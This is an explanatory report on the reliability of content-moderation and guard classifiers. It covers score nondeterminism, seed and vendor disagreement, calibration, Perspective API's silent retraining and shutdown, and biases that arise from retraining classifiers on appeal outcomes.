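An operator who runs an open model can use methods that require access to its internals, such as integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tested this method by removing the words it had picked out. The model's confidence fell by 0.72 to 0.82, so its decisions did depend on those words.

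The words that appear to drive a classifier's decision may not be the ones a person would choose. Some tools display a model's attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared these weights with the words that annotators had marked as the reason for a label, and measured an overlap of only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model to attend to the marked words raised the overlap to 0.572. The low initial overlap doesn't show that the weights misdescribe the model, since the model may have relied on words the annotators didn't mark.

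Researchers haven't agreed on how to judge explanations of a classifier's decisions. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), two measures of how well highlighted words match the words people chose had a correlation of 0.01, so the explanation method that scores best on one may score poorly on the other.

A language model can also write a reason for its decision, such as "The reply calls the customer's purchase useless." This is easier to read than a list of contributions, but the model may not have used it to reach the score. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) accepts the criticism that existing tests of such explanations only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The operator can judge whether the stated reason fits the reply, but can't tell from it what would have lowered the score to 0.19.

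## Experiments on whether scores repeat and whether classifiers agree

An operator who can't find out why a reply scored 0.21 can still check whether it would get the same score again and whether another classifier would agree. Researchers have tested this by keeping the text the same and running a model repeatedly, retraining it with a different random seed, or giving the text to a different classifier. Running a model again rarely changes its verdict. But in one study, two models that differed only in their seed disagreed on about 8% of a set of hard texts. In another, two models with the same detection rate disagreed on about 8% of harmful prompts.

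### The same model, run again

A language model picks tokens according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but the same text still sometimes gets different answers when it is run again.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

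A server saves time by processing several users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the programs that do the arithmetic split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same message can therefore get a slightly different score when the server is busy. The lab points out that the server itself is deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would always produce the same results. But an operator controls only its own requests. In the formula D(x) = R(a(x), s(x)), other users' messages can affect s(x) even though they aren't part of x.

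The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new programs took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26, although the lab had done little to optimise them.

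LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the lab's work, for SGLang, a widely available program that runs language models. An operator who wants repeatable scores must also keep the same hardware, because changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

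The Feynman answers were long, so one different token could change everything after it. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict is more susceptible to this than one that gives its verdict in the first token, because the second model generates no earlier tokens that could differ.

### How often the verdict changes

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch size affects a yes-or-no outcome: whether a model refuses a harmful request. Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of real changes of about 0.16% for the three small models tested. The other 46 were scoring program errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different outcome. In a larger, automatically scored test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

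Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had changed. Of these, 22 changed again with standard software, and none changed with software that ignores batch size. This is good evidence that batch size caused those changes, at least on the one type of server tested.

Judging tasks can be less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models that evaluate other models' answers and measured how often repeated trials gave conflicting verdicts. At temperature zero, this flip rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. All of GPT-4.1-mini's instability came from 7 of the 29 questions, one of which had a flip rate of 50%. An operator who sees only the 7.9% average could miss that the conflicting verdicts are concentrated in a few questions.

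In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged 100 contested moderation cases 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1. Each case got the same verdict in every run, with 84 approved and 16 removed, but the model's reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half the cases. If an engine logs the model's reasoning, an auditor who reruns a case may get the same verdict with a different reason from the one logged.

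*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran most of its content-moderation tests five times and found that each system's accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0074. But individual verdicts can change without affecting accuracy, for example if ten wrong verdicts become right and ten right ones become wrong. One model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on 260 to 299 of 1,400 prompts, depending on the run. For those prompts, the outcome would depend on what the policy engine does when a fact is missing.

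### Why only scores near the threshold matter

Suppose rounding can move a score by at most δ, and the rule's threshold is t. The verdict on a message x can then change only if

|s(x) − t| ≤ δ

If the threshold is 0.8 and δ is 0.002, a message that scores 0.801 could get either verdict, but rounding won't change the verdict for one that scores 0.95. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" also has a threshold, which is 0.5.

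Variation that does not cross a policy rule's threshold does not change the rule's decision. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Rounding changed the wording of 9.34% of the outputs in the main test, but the researchers measured no effect on the safety outcomes.

If a service rounds an internal score to one of six values, an internal change of 0.001 can move the published score by 0.2. This is one possible reason that AgentCore blocked the Japanese sentence three times out of four.

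### The same training data, a different seed

A frozen classifier may give the same verdict every time, but that verdict may still depend on random choices made during training. A number called the seed determines those choices. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data and changed only the seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the part of the model that produces the label. The researchers kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model trained on the same data.

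They reported two measures of disagreement. The first is the share of texts on which at least one version disagrees with the others. The second is the share of pairs of versions that disagree on a text, averaged over all the texts. If k of M versions flag a text, the share of pairs that disagree is

2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

A text that 5 of the 35 versions flag counts as about 25% towards the second measure and in full towards the first. The table compares both measures with the published model's error rate on the four test sets.

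| Test set | Published model's errors | Texts with any disagreement | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 16.6% | 28.6% | 6.8% |
| DynaHate | 41.9% | 34.1% | 8.4% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.9% | 34.4% | 8.7% |
| HateXplain | 32.2% | 31.9% | 8.4% |

Overall, 34.2% of texts got conflicting verdicts, and 8.3% of pairs disagreed. For a second set of 16 classifiers, trained on different data, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. On a typical disputed text, about 86% of the versions agree, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare the 34.2% to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases. The 8.3% is more useful to someone whose post a platform has removed, because it is the average chance that two versions with different seeds would disagree about a text from these sets.

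The rate is probably lower for ordinary messages, because the researchers chose test sets designed to be difficult. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the versions sometimes disagreed even about texts that all the human annotators had labelled the same way. Disagreement also varied by subject. In the first set of classifiers, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts got conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men.

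*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper on medical models, cites a result that two models trained with different seeds should disagree about as often as each is wrong. The toxicity classifiers disagreed much less than that. If two versions each misclassify 41.9% of the DynaHate texts and disagree on 8.4%, they are both wrong on about 38%. Most of their mistakes therefore come from the data or the type of model, and a different seed wouldn't fix them.

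A high score doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) trained language models on tabular data using different random seeds, and found erratic predictions even in regions where one would expect the model to be confident.

### Two guards with the same detection rate

In Waibl and colleagues' data, Ministral 3B and PolyGuard-Qwen each detected 92.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts. Ministral 3B is a small general-purpose model, and PolyGuard-Qwen is a guard model. The table shows how an engine whose only rule is "block whatever the classifier labels harmful" would treat those prompts with each classifier. The two approximate entries follow from the detection rates.

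| | PolyGuard blocks | PolyGuard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral blocks | about 976 | 46 |
| Ministral allows | 45 | about 33 |

The two classifiers give opposite verdicts on 91 prompts, or 8.3%. An operator who replaced one with the other would see the same detection rate and the same rule, but the engine would allow 46 harmful prompts that it used to block and block 45 others that it used to allow. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each classifier's detection rate moved by only about 0.1 percentage points from run to run.

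Ministral wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for PolyGuard. Another guard model, Granite Guardian, matched PolyGuard more closely, detecting 93.1% of harmful prompts and also wrongly flagging 0.3% of harmless ones. Granite Guardian and PolyGuard still disagreed on 46 harmful prompts.

The table also shows that two classifiers' mistakes can overlap more than chance would predict. If Ministral and PolyGuard made independent mistakes, they would both miss the same 6 or so prompts out of 1,100, but they both missed about 33. Blocking whatever either one flags would therefore raise detection to about 97%, rather than the 99.5% expected from independent mistakes.

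### Different vendors, different ideas of hate speech

Classifiers disagree more when their vendors have different ideas of what to flag. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems about 1.34 million sentences built from templates. Most combined the name of one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, and some added a call to act. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417.

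Some of this disagreement reflects different scales more than different judgements. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the scores and labels that OpenAI's service flags text scoring from 0.40 and Mistral's from 0.629. If an operator writes "block above 0.5" for both, the engine allows some text that OpenAI would flag and blocks some that Mistral wouldn't flag. Setting a separate threshold for each vendor would solve that problem.

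Changing the threshold wouldn't resolve other disagreements. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. For positive sentences that contained racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142. No sensible threshold would make OpenAI's service block a sentence that scores 0.03. The systems seem to differ in whether they classify praise for a hateful group, or a slur in a friendly sentence, as hate speech. If an operator's rule prohibits "hate speech" without addressing these cases, whether such sentences are blocked depends on the vendor.

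Fasching and Lelkes observe that the bias may have moved "upstream" into the scores, even though OpenAI's and Mistral's services appear to use the same cut-off for every group. The template sentences allow clean comparisons between groups, but they lack the context and coded language of real abuse. Vendors may also have changed these systems since the tests.

### Whether 0.8 means the same thing everywhere

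A score of 0.8 means the same frequency of violations from any classifier that is well calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 test sets and found them poorly calibrated. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Three of the four models whose scores they plotted made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On prompts written to defeat safety measures, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9%, although its F1 score was 92.8%.

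The error also varied with the text. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so an operator can't measure it on one set and apply the same correction to all text.

Newer models have had lower errors on their own test sets. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average error of 8.75% for its best model. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard trained to output only a label had an error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. These figures come from different data, so they don't show exactly how much guard models have improved.

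A guard's good average performance may not hold in a new setting. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy that accepts a guard's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person or a stronger model. The researchers chose the threshold on development data, then applied it to kinds of input the guard hadn't seen, including agents' actions. Without special calibration training, the guard was accurate on the cases it kept but would have escalated most cases. An engine with this rule would escalate far more often than its operator had planned.

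Even perfect calibration wouldn't make classifiers agree. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every item the average rate. If 10% of messages are violations, a classifier that scores every message 0.1 has no calibration error, but a rule that blocks above 0.8 will never block anything. A second classifier that scores violations 1 and everything else 0 is also perfectly calibrated, and the same rule blocks every violation. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), separates the two properties:

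Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the scores separate violations from other messages. Uncertainty depends only on how common violations are. Both classifiers have a reliability term of zero. The first also has zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.09, while the second has a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of zero.

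### How much traffic lies near a threshold

The number of users these variations affect depends on how many real messages score close to a threshold, which none of these experiments measured. Their test sets may also skew the results. Gomez and colleagues used hard texts, and Kadadekar's 55 cases had already changed once, so both would tend to overstate the problem for ordinary traffic. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts, which probably makes their systems look steadier and more alike than they would be in use.

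If an engine checks a million messages a day and a rounding change could flip the verdict on 0.01% of them, 100 messages a day are affected. At 1%, the number is 10,000. An operator could estimate this number by counting the logged scores near the threshold and running those messages through the classifier again. Estimating how many verdicts depend on the seed or the vendor takes more work, because the operator has to run a second classifier on the same traffic.

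## Audits of classifiers that changed while thresholds stayed the same

A vendor can retrain a classifier and keep serving it to customers under the same name. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service for scoring toxic comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. When researchers rescored about 99,000 short texts in 2023, roughly half as many scored above 0.5 as in 2020.

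### What a Perspective score meant

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment in the usual way, as one rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training labels were looser, because annotators could label a comment toxic either for being rude or because it might drive people away.

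Explanations of what a Perspective score means also differ. A GitHub user, quoting Perspective's documentation, says a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. In a 2019 description of the API, Google calls the score a level of confidence in the label. Hartmann and colleagues say the score matches no real-world frequency, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless.

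The choice of dataset makes a big difference. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that balanced set, so that a comment scoring 0.8 had 4 to 1 odds of being toxic. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become 4 × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.21 to 1, so about 17% of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic.

Operators wrote rules based on the score despite these uncertainties. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes software for comment sections, rejects comments above a set threshold, 0.8 by default. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator, according to Jigsaw (2021). By 2023, developers were also using Perspective to keep generative models from producing toxic replies, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023). Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports total use of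 almost two billion calls a day.

### Why Jigsaw kept retraining it

Jigsaw had good reasons to change the model. Fortune (2017) reported that the tool rated phrases such as "I am a gay black woman" as toxic, mistakes that a frozen classifier would have kept making. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where annotators had labelled most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender as toxic. Jigsaw responded that it was constantly refining its models, and in 2021 it promised to "continuously train and retrain" them.

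The largest documented change came on December 9, 2021, when Jigsaw launched a single multilingual model for ten new languages, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). Jigsaw left the existing languages, including English, on their old models but planned to move them over time. The developers had 38 million labelled training records, drawn from text that customers had sent to the service.

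In tests on English, a randomly chosen toxic comment scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97.4% of the time with the old model and 97.7% with the new one. The upgrade could still change which comments a rule blocks, because this measure depends only on the order of the scores. If a new model halved every score, the measure would stay the same, but a comment that used to score 0.9 would score 0.45 and pass a rule that blocks above 0.5.

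The interface gave customers no way to notice such a change. Google's 2019 description includes no field for choosing a model version in the request or for reporting one in the response. The "v1alpha1" in the web address is the version of the interface, not the model. Hartmann and colleagues were still using the same address in August 2026.

### The same texts, scored in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and then split each sentence into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts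 with Perspective in February 2023.

| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |

According to these counts, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 46%. The paper's text gives 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure.

The fall is a net change. Pozzobon and colleagues found that 232 prompts had moved from below the cut-off to above it, and the counts imply that about 10,300 had moved the other way. A rule that blocked prompts scoring above 0.5 would therefore have treated more than one prompt in ten differently. It would have allowed nearly half of the prompts it used to block, and blocked 0.3% of those it used to allow.

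The ten largest changes in each direction mostly look like corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt about "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. But these are extreme cases. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't have people label the thousands of other prompts that crossed the threshold, so their results don't show how often the new verdict was better.

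The scores of the full sentences show how much the effect depends on the threshold:

| Rule | Sentences blocked with the 2020 scores | Sentences blocked with the 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Block at 0.25 or more | about 75,000 | 50,743 |
| Block at 0.5 or more | about 50,000 | 24,947 |
| Block at 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of blocks fell by a third at the strictest threshold and by nearly four fifths at the most lenient one. The distribution of threat scores moved about twice as far as that of toxicity scores, so a customer with a rule on threats might have seen a larger change.

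The way the dataset was built probably exaggerates the fall. Web pages contain far more harmless sentences than toxic ones, so a search for 25,000 sentences with very high scores will also pick up many harmless ones that the old model scored too high, such as the one about the football club. Any better model would lower those scores. Such mistakes make up a smaller share of ordinary traffic, so the change would probably affect a smaller share of messages there.

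### Rankings that changed within six months

The change from 2020 to 2023 could have come from one large update or many small ones. Pozzobon and colleagues also found changes over a much shorter period, using HELM, a Stanford benchmark for comparing language models. HELM gives each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, collects five continuations of each, and reports the share that Perspective scores as toxic. It had been public for less than six months when the team rescored the stored continuations in April 2023.

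Of the 37 models, 13 got a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), although its share of toxic continuations fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its own result did not change. The models with the lowest toxicity hardly moved. Results for recently added models stayed the same, as one would expect if Perspective had changed after HELM scored the older ones.

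A small change in scores can reverse the ranking of candidates whose scores are close. For example, a company might choose between two agents by how often their replies break a toxicity rule. If it tested one in January and the other in June, a change to the classifier between the tests could reverse the result.

Pozzobon and colleagues found an even larger shift for UDDIA, a months-old method for making language models less toxic. When they rescored the same text, its average maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the difference. Jigsaw posted some updates to an online group but warned that it couldn't announce every one.

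### Whether "block above 0.5" is still the same rule

Jigsaw changed the classifier, so the customer's rule blocks different content even though its text did not change. A tool such as Cedar Analysis compares only the text of rules, so it would find no difference.

Which description matters more depends on what the operator meant by 0.5. If they meant "block whatever most readers would find toxic", a more accurate classifier applies the same policy better. Many operators instead try several thresholds on their own traffic and keep the one that blocks an acceptable number of messages. They have checked that threshold with only one version of the classifier, so it is untested after retraining.

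An operator could move the threshold to restore the old number of blocks, which can keep the moderators' workload steady but can't restore the old verdicts. In RealToxicityPrompts, blocking at 0.5 or more with the 2023 scores stops almost exactly as many sentences as blocking at 0.75 or more did with the 2020 scores, but not all the same ones. The sentence about the football club would pass, and some newly recognised insults would be blocked.

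### What 241 papers add

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers to see how widely researchers depended on Perspective. They read the passages that mentioned the service and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
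| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The review shows how many results might be affected, but not that all of them changed. Hartmann and colleagues didn't measure how far Perspective's scores had moved since those papers appeared. They cite Pozzobon and colleagues for the effect of what they call silent retraining. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey that says Perspective's scores vary significantly over time, cites the same work. The three papers therefore provide only one set of measurements, from Pozzobon and colleagues.

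Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected new Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and others that the reviewed papers had cited. Anyone can now compare these with the scores from 2020 and 2023, but the comparison won't show which model version produced each score because Perspective doesn't report it. The archive records the time of each query instead.

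### What this means for live blocking

Both studies concern research, and neither measured how many comments a live rule blocked before and after an update. Operators applied fixed thresholds to the same service, so the changes very likely altered some of their decisions too, but the size of the effect is hard to infer.

Researchers conventionally use a cut-off of 0.5, but Jigsaw told VentureBeat, for its article *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, that most Perspective users set high thresholds. In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of blocks fell most at high thresholds, but the old model's mistakes were probably most overrepresented there too. Some operators may also have seen an announcement and adjusted their thresholds.

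Lower scores can also loosen rules that approve comments. The New York Times used Perspective to help approve the comments most likely to pass a manual review. If a newspaper approves everything below 0.2 and an update lowers the scores, more comments appear without a moderator reading them. The same update also leads a forum that rejects everything above 0.8 to publish more.

Changes to a classifier also make past decisions hard to audit. Suppose a platform banned a player in 2020 because a message scored 0.85, and the player complains in 2023. The platform can confirm from its log that 0.85 was above the threshold. But if it sends the message to Perspective again and gets 0.10, it can't tell whether the first score was normal for the old model or a one-off fault, because Jigsaw didn't let customers call earlier versions.

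### Which services let a customer keep a version

A vendor can report which version of a classifier produced a score without letting customers keep using that version. Wikimedia did this with ORES, a service that estimates whether an edit to Wikipedia is damaging. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016) gives an example in which retraining lowers the estimated probability that an edit is damaging from 0.286 to 0.180, and the version in the response changes from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2. A tool that flagged edits above 0.25 would stop flagging this one. Its operator could see from the version number that the model had changed, and Wikimedia had announced the change in advance.

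Hartmann and colleagues find the same weakness in OpenAI's moderation service as in Perspective. Customers request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI may change the model behind that name. An operator whose rule uses this name may get improvements without any work, but has to find out from the results whether the rule's threshold still suits the current model.

Amazon's AgentCore returns guardrail scores without a classifier version. In Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, a customer can probably keep one version of the formal policy, but the configuration has no setting for doing the same with the model that translates text into logic.

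The surest way to keep a version is to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. An operator who saves a copy of a guard model such as Llama Guard can use it indefinitely without a vendor replacing it. They also have to save the written policy that the model receives with each message, because rewording it can change the verdicts. Hartmann and colleagues note that people track versions of these instructions no more carefully than vendors tracked versions of their models.

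An old classifier can become less accurate as language and behaviour change. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on comments from different periods. The share of comments attacking someone's identity rose by about three percentage points, and the classifier became slightly more likely to miss toxic comments. A monitor that compared the overall distribution of the text didn't raise an alarm. An operator who pins a version therefore still needs to check it against recent messages.

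If a vendor doesn't offer versions, an operator can detect changes by regularly rescoring the same texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks such as HELM rescore a control set whenever a new model is added, and rescore everything if the control set's results change. A policy engine could do the same with a few hundred saved messages every night. Rounding on a busy server might change a few scores slightly, whereas the average score of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by 0.10. A control set shows a change only after the vendor has made it. Testing before an upgrade requires access to both versions.

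### When the old classifier disappears

Closing a service forces every customer to replace the classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw said it would accept requests for access and higher usage limits until February 2026, so customers had at least ten months' notice of the closure, though they had no guarantee of any notice before an ordinary retraining.

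An operator can't simply reuse a threshold after switching services. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service gave the same hateful sentences much higher scores on average than Perspective did. A forum that rejects comments above 0.8 would probably reject many more if it switched from Perspective to Mistral's service and kept its threshold. AWS's violence score measures severity, so a score of 0.8 isn't a probability.

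Some replacements may not use a score. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise users of its Perspective plugin to switch to tools based on general language models. An operator who asks such a model for a yes-or-no answer has to describe in words what to block. This gives them more control over the definition than Perspective did, but they can't learn how to write it from their experience with the old threshold.

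To choose a new threshold, an operator can score the same saved messages with both classifiers and compare the verdicts. A sample labelled by people would also show which classifier is right when the two disagree. The comparison requires Perspective scores, and no new ones will be available after December 31, so an operator who saved only the messages has to run them through Perspective by then. Operators who miss the date can still use the archive of 5.9 million scores, but its comments come from 77 research datasets and may not resemble their own traffic.

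If operators do nothing when a classifier service closes, the outcome depends on how their engine handles a missing score. The Coral Project's plugin waits 300 milliseconds for Perspective by default, then skips the toxicity analysis. If the closed service doesn't answer, a site still using the plugin may publish comments that it would have rejected before the closure. An engine that blocks when it can't get a score, as AgentCore does, would stop every comment instead.

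## How retraining on enforcement outcomes can mislead a classifier

A policy engine creates a record whenever it blocks a message, a user appeals or a reviewer overturns the decision. Using these records as labelled examples to retrain the classifier costs less than paying annotators. But the classifier's outputs affect which records exist, and some of its mistakes are recorded as correct decisions or not recorded at all.

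### From a verdict to a training label

Suppose the shop with the broken kettle also checks its customers' messages and blocks any that score above 0.8 for abusiveness. The loop has five steps:

1. The classifier scores a message.
2. The rule compares the score with 0.8, and the engine allows or blocks the message.
3. Some of the customers whose messages it blocked appeal.
4. A reviewer reads each appealed message and either restores it or upholds the block.
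5. The shop turns these records into labels, retrains the classifier and puts the new version behind the same rule.

In the last step, the shop has to choose a label for each kind of record.

| What happened | Likely label | How the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, no complaint | Acceptable | Nobody reported the abuse |
| Allowed, then reported and removed | Violation | The reviewer made a mistake |
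| Blocked, then restored | Acceptable | The reviewer restored it as a favour |
| Blocked, appeal rejected | Violation | The reviewer misread it in the same way as the classifier |
| Blocked, no appeal | Violation, or no label | The customer gave up |

The messages in the last row cause the most trouble. If the shop labels them as violations, it trains the new classifier to repeat the old one's wrongful blocks. If the shop leaves them out, the new classifier can't learn from them.

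### Two groups that appeal at different rates

Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless messages from each of two groups of customers. In group A, 30% of the senders appeal, but in group B only 3% do, perhaps because the appeal form is in a language they don't read well. Every appeal succeeds, and the shop counts every unappealed block as correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
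| Wrongful blocks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed and restored, labelled acceptable | 300 | 30 |
| Not appealed, labelled violations | 700 | 970 |

The training set now contains 1,670 harmless messages labelled as abuse. If the new classifier can tell the two groups' messages apart and its scores match the proportion labelled as abuse, it will score these messages 0.70 for group A and 0.97 for group B. With the threshold at 0.8, the engine will stop blocking group A's messages but keep blocking group B's. The original classifier made the same number of errors for both groups, but retraining on the appeal outcomes corrected only group A's. If the new classifier can't tell the groups apart, it will score all these messages about 0.84, and the engine will keep blocking both groups' messages.

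In this example, appeals correct an error only if more than 20% of the affected senders appeal, because the score has to fall from 1 to below the threshold of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, more than half would have to appeal. A real training set would also include similar messages that the engine allowed, which could lower the scores further.

The appeals also mislead the shop about how often its classifier makes mistakes. It restored 300 messages from group A and 30 from group B, so the classifier seems to make a tenth as many mistakes on group B. The shop could correct for this by dividing the number of restored messages by the appeal rate among *wrongful* blocks, but it knows only the rate among all blocks. Suppose it also rightly blocked 1,000 messages from group B, and none of those senders appealed. The overall appeal rate is then 1.5%, and the shop would estimate 2,000 wrongful blocks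 instead of the actual 1,000.

Successful appeals are more useful as a lower bound on wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that this bound holds whatever the appeal rate, as long as reviewers judge the same evidence by the same standard. If a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong but reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal, it has broken that promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves unjustified.

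However, a low count of restored messages doesn't prove that few blocks were wrong. Suppose the shop blocked 10,000 messages from each group and promised that at most 2% of blocks would be wrong. In both groups, 10% were actually wrong, but restored messages amount to 3% of blocks for group A and only 0.3% for group B, so the count shows a broken promise only for group A. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this check protects groups less if they appeal less. They also warn that a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals, and that reviewers who share the classifier's blind spots will leave its errors in place.

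### Errors that produce no labels

Leaving unappealed blocks out of the training data avoids the false labels, but most of the remaining labels come from messages the engine allowed. Researchers call such labels one-sided. The best-known example is bank lending, where a bank must lend to applicants to find out whether they repay.

Suppose an operator's policy engine blocks any kind of agent action for which more than 20% of past cases were violations. For one kind of action, the true rate is 15%, but 5 of the first 20 cases happen to be violations, which has about a one-in-ten chance. The estimate is then 25%, so the engine blocks every later case. Blocked cases produce no new outcomes, so the estimate stays at 25%. If the true rate were 25% and the estimate from the first cases were 15%, the engine would allow the action, and later violations would raise the estimate until the engine blocked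 it. Retraining only on the outcomes of allowed actions therefore tends to reveal missed violations but preserve wrongful blocks.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a "greedy" learner, which accepts the cases its current model predicts it should accept and retrains on the results, can remain wrong however long it runs. In their proof, one tenth of cases share no features with the others, so outcomes elsewhere provide no information about them. These cases should be accepted, but only by a narrow margin. The initial sample has a fixed chance of putting them on the wrong side of the cutoff, and the learner may then never accept one again. Its expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

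They also compared the greedy learner with one that explores by leaning toward accepting cases unlike those it has already seen. They used ten public datasets, trained each initial model on 5% of the data, and then revealed outcomes only for accepted cases. The loss for each wrong decision was the distance between the case's expected outcome and the cutoff. The table shows total losses on four of the datasets, with the cutoff set so that half the cases fell below it.

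| Dataset | Linear model, greedy | Linear model, exploring | Logistic model, greedy | Logistic model, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 164.2 | 74.6 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Customer churn | 47.0 | 14.9 | 61.0 | 34.9 |
| German credit | 14.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 20.3 |
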